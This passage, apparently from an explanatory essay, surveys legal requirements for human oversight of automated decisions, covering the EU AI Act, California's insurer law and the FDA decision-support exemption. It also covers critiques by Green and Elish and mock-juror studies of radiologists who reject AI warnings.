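The EU's AI Act regulates the system's design as well as the decision. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in lending, welfare, policing, courts and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to:

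- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. For software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The second person adds less protection if both find the same suggested match convincing.

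The duty concerning automation bias is weak because a provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias but need not show that they can resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the focus on providers neglects bias caused by a system's design and the setting in which people use it. Awareness alone may also have little effect. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, professionals who had been warned that an AI might discriminate followed it as often as others followed a fair one.

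The online essay *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* objects that Article 14 ignores people's tendency to trust accurate systems more and so become less likely to notice their failures. Article 14 requires oversight to suit a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require extra evidence that oversight works when the system is more capable than its overseer.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep an older credit model outside these rules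 for years, and would have a reason not to redesign it.

### Insurers' denials and the medical device exemption

California regulates health insurers' decisions more directly. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not base its assessment solely on data about groups of patients.

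The law still lets software approve care, so it concentrates human review on the decisions most likely to hurt patients. But it does not ensure that reviewers are careful. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The law might not have helped the families suing over nH Predict either, because federal law overrides many state rules for Medicare plans.

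Since 2016, the main US federal rule on decision support for doctors has exempted software from being treated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets them out. The software must work with medical information, make recommendations to a health professional and not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. AI that reads mammograms is therefore a device, even if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

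The rule concerns what the software is intended to do, and does not require doctors to review its reasoning. The CORA experiment suggested that showing the reasoning can increase reliance on wrong advice. A mediocre program that shows its reasons may avoid the FDA's device review, while a more accurate one that cannot show them has to go through it. The distinction still makes some sense, because a doctor can look up a cited guideline, whereas only testing can show whether an opaque program works. It makes less sense if doctors have no time to check, or if the displayed reasons are not the ones that produced the answer.

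The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, then replaced that version on 29 January with the one now in use, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency now tolerates some software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. According to the National Law Review, it will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software for emergencies is therefore more likely to count as a device. The guidance explains how the FDA interprets the law but is not binding.

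### What the laws demand and leave out

The table compares what each law requires.

| Law | Power to change the result | Competence | Access to reasons | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People can contest the decision and, in most cases, ask for human intervention | In guidelines only | The person affected can get an explanation | Not mentioned |
| UK Act | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | Not specified | The person affected gets information about the decision | Only the role of profiling |
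| California privacy rules | Required | Reviewer must understand the output | Reviewer must analyse the output and other information | Not mentioned |
| California insurer law | Only a clinician may deny care | Licence and relevant expertise | Clinician must consider the patient's case | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | Required | Required, with training | Overseer must be able to interpret the output | Overseer must be able to stay aware of it |
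| US device exemption | Assumed | User must be a health professional | Software must show its basis | In guidance |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. The AI Act's "necessary support" could include enough time, and a reviewer can hardly analyse a file in one second. But an overworked official could more easily enforce a caseload limit than either standard. A fixed minimum time would have drawbacks, since simple cases need little time and reviewers can wait out the minimum without reading anything.

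The laws also focus on whether the reviewer can intervene, and mostly do not require evidence that intervening improves decisions. An organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules with trained staff who have full authority and still make more mistakes than the software alone. Proposed Rule 707, which would have tested machine evidence in American courts, by contrast covered the machine's reliability but not the human's review.

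### Green's and Elish's objections

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad systems look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. According to Green, people generally cannot do what the policies expect, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that governments can still point to the human as a safeguard, which lets them adopt flawed or controversial software without fixing it or asking whether they should use it at all. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

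Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for a decision, the agency would have to justify that use and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having limited control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

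One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a control-room light made it appear closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Investigators partly blamed the operators, who had acted on this misleading information. The subpostmasters held responsible for nonexistent losses recorded by Horizon are a more extreme case.

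Both objections have merit, but neither shows that the law should stop requiring human review. The first step of Green's argument is too broad if it means that people can never catch an algorithm's mistakes. Allegheny's hotline workers recognised some faulty scores, and child-protection workers elsewhere used a score to make better decisions. But oversight often fails, which supports Green's demand that agencies show it works in their own setting.

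Removing human reviewers can also remove a safeguard that nobody has replaced. Compliance officers could have prevented some of Robodebt's false debts if the scheme had not removed their checks. Proper review of the scheme before its launch would probably have prevented more, as Green could argue, but an agency can require both that review and checks by officers.

The person affected, a tribunal or a court can question someone who has to sign a decision, which is a reason to keep a person answerable even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. People can also enforce a duty to provide human review when an organisation neglects it. A promise of human review helped part of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth proceed.

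Elish's objection is strongest when the law holds the reviewer responsible for everything, and weaker when the organisation and the developer also have duties. Under the AI Act, a hospital that assigns an untrained nurse to oversee a high-risk system breaks the law itself, whatever the nurse does. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product. People injured by a defective program will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, but they will still have to prove that the program was defective and caused the harm.

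### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Doctors' legal risk also affects whether they override an AI. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. But when it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care got no similar protection.

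Missed diagnoses show a similar imbalance. In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. Participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if an AI had detected the problem. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, published by the radiology software company AZmed, reports that 72.9% sided against the radiologist in that situation. If the AI had also missed the problem, this did little to protect the radiologist, according to notes for the podcast Code & Cure.

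AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI was wrong. That information matters because rejecting an AI's warning is often correct. Suppose one scan in 100 shows a bleed, and an AI flags 95% of the scans with a bleed and 5% of the others. Only about 16% of the flagged scans would show a bleed. Jurors hear only about the correct flag that a radiologist rejected, even though the radiologist may have been right to reject dozens of others.

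The way a hospital organises the work may also affect how jurors judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors. In both versions of the case, an AI flagged a brain scan, the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the warning.

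The diagnosis was equally wrong in both versions, so the 22-point difference came from how the radiologist had reached it. Trials have not shown that giving an opinion before seeing the AI's makes doctors more accurate, but doing so might still protect them in court. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of reading the scan before the warning from the benefit of reading it twice, because no version had the radiologist read it twice after the warning.

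These attitudes give radiologists a reason to follow a warning they believe is false. Like the judges in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, radiologists who fear blame will choose the cautious option at a lower level of risk, so some patients will get extra scans that do more harm than good on average.

The same pressure would help if radiologists were rejecting too many correct warnings. It discourages doctors from overriding an AI's alarm far more than from disagreeing with its all-clear, because the AI's failure to find a problem gives the doctor little legal protection. A hospital that wants doctors to reject false alarms would therefore need to do more than change its formal rules. For instance, it could record the AI's error rates so that its lawyers can explain them to a jury.

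The size of the effect in real cases is uncertain. Participants judged short written summaries, without a full trial or deliberation with other jurors. In a real malpractice trial, experts testify about what a competent doctor would have done. Most claims never reach a jury, but doctors and insurers settle claims partly according to what they expect a jury to decide, so jurors' attitudes can influence medical practice even without a trial.
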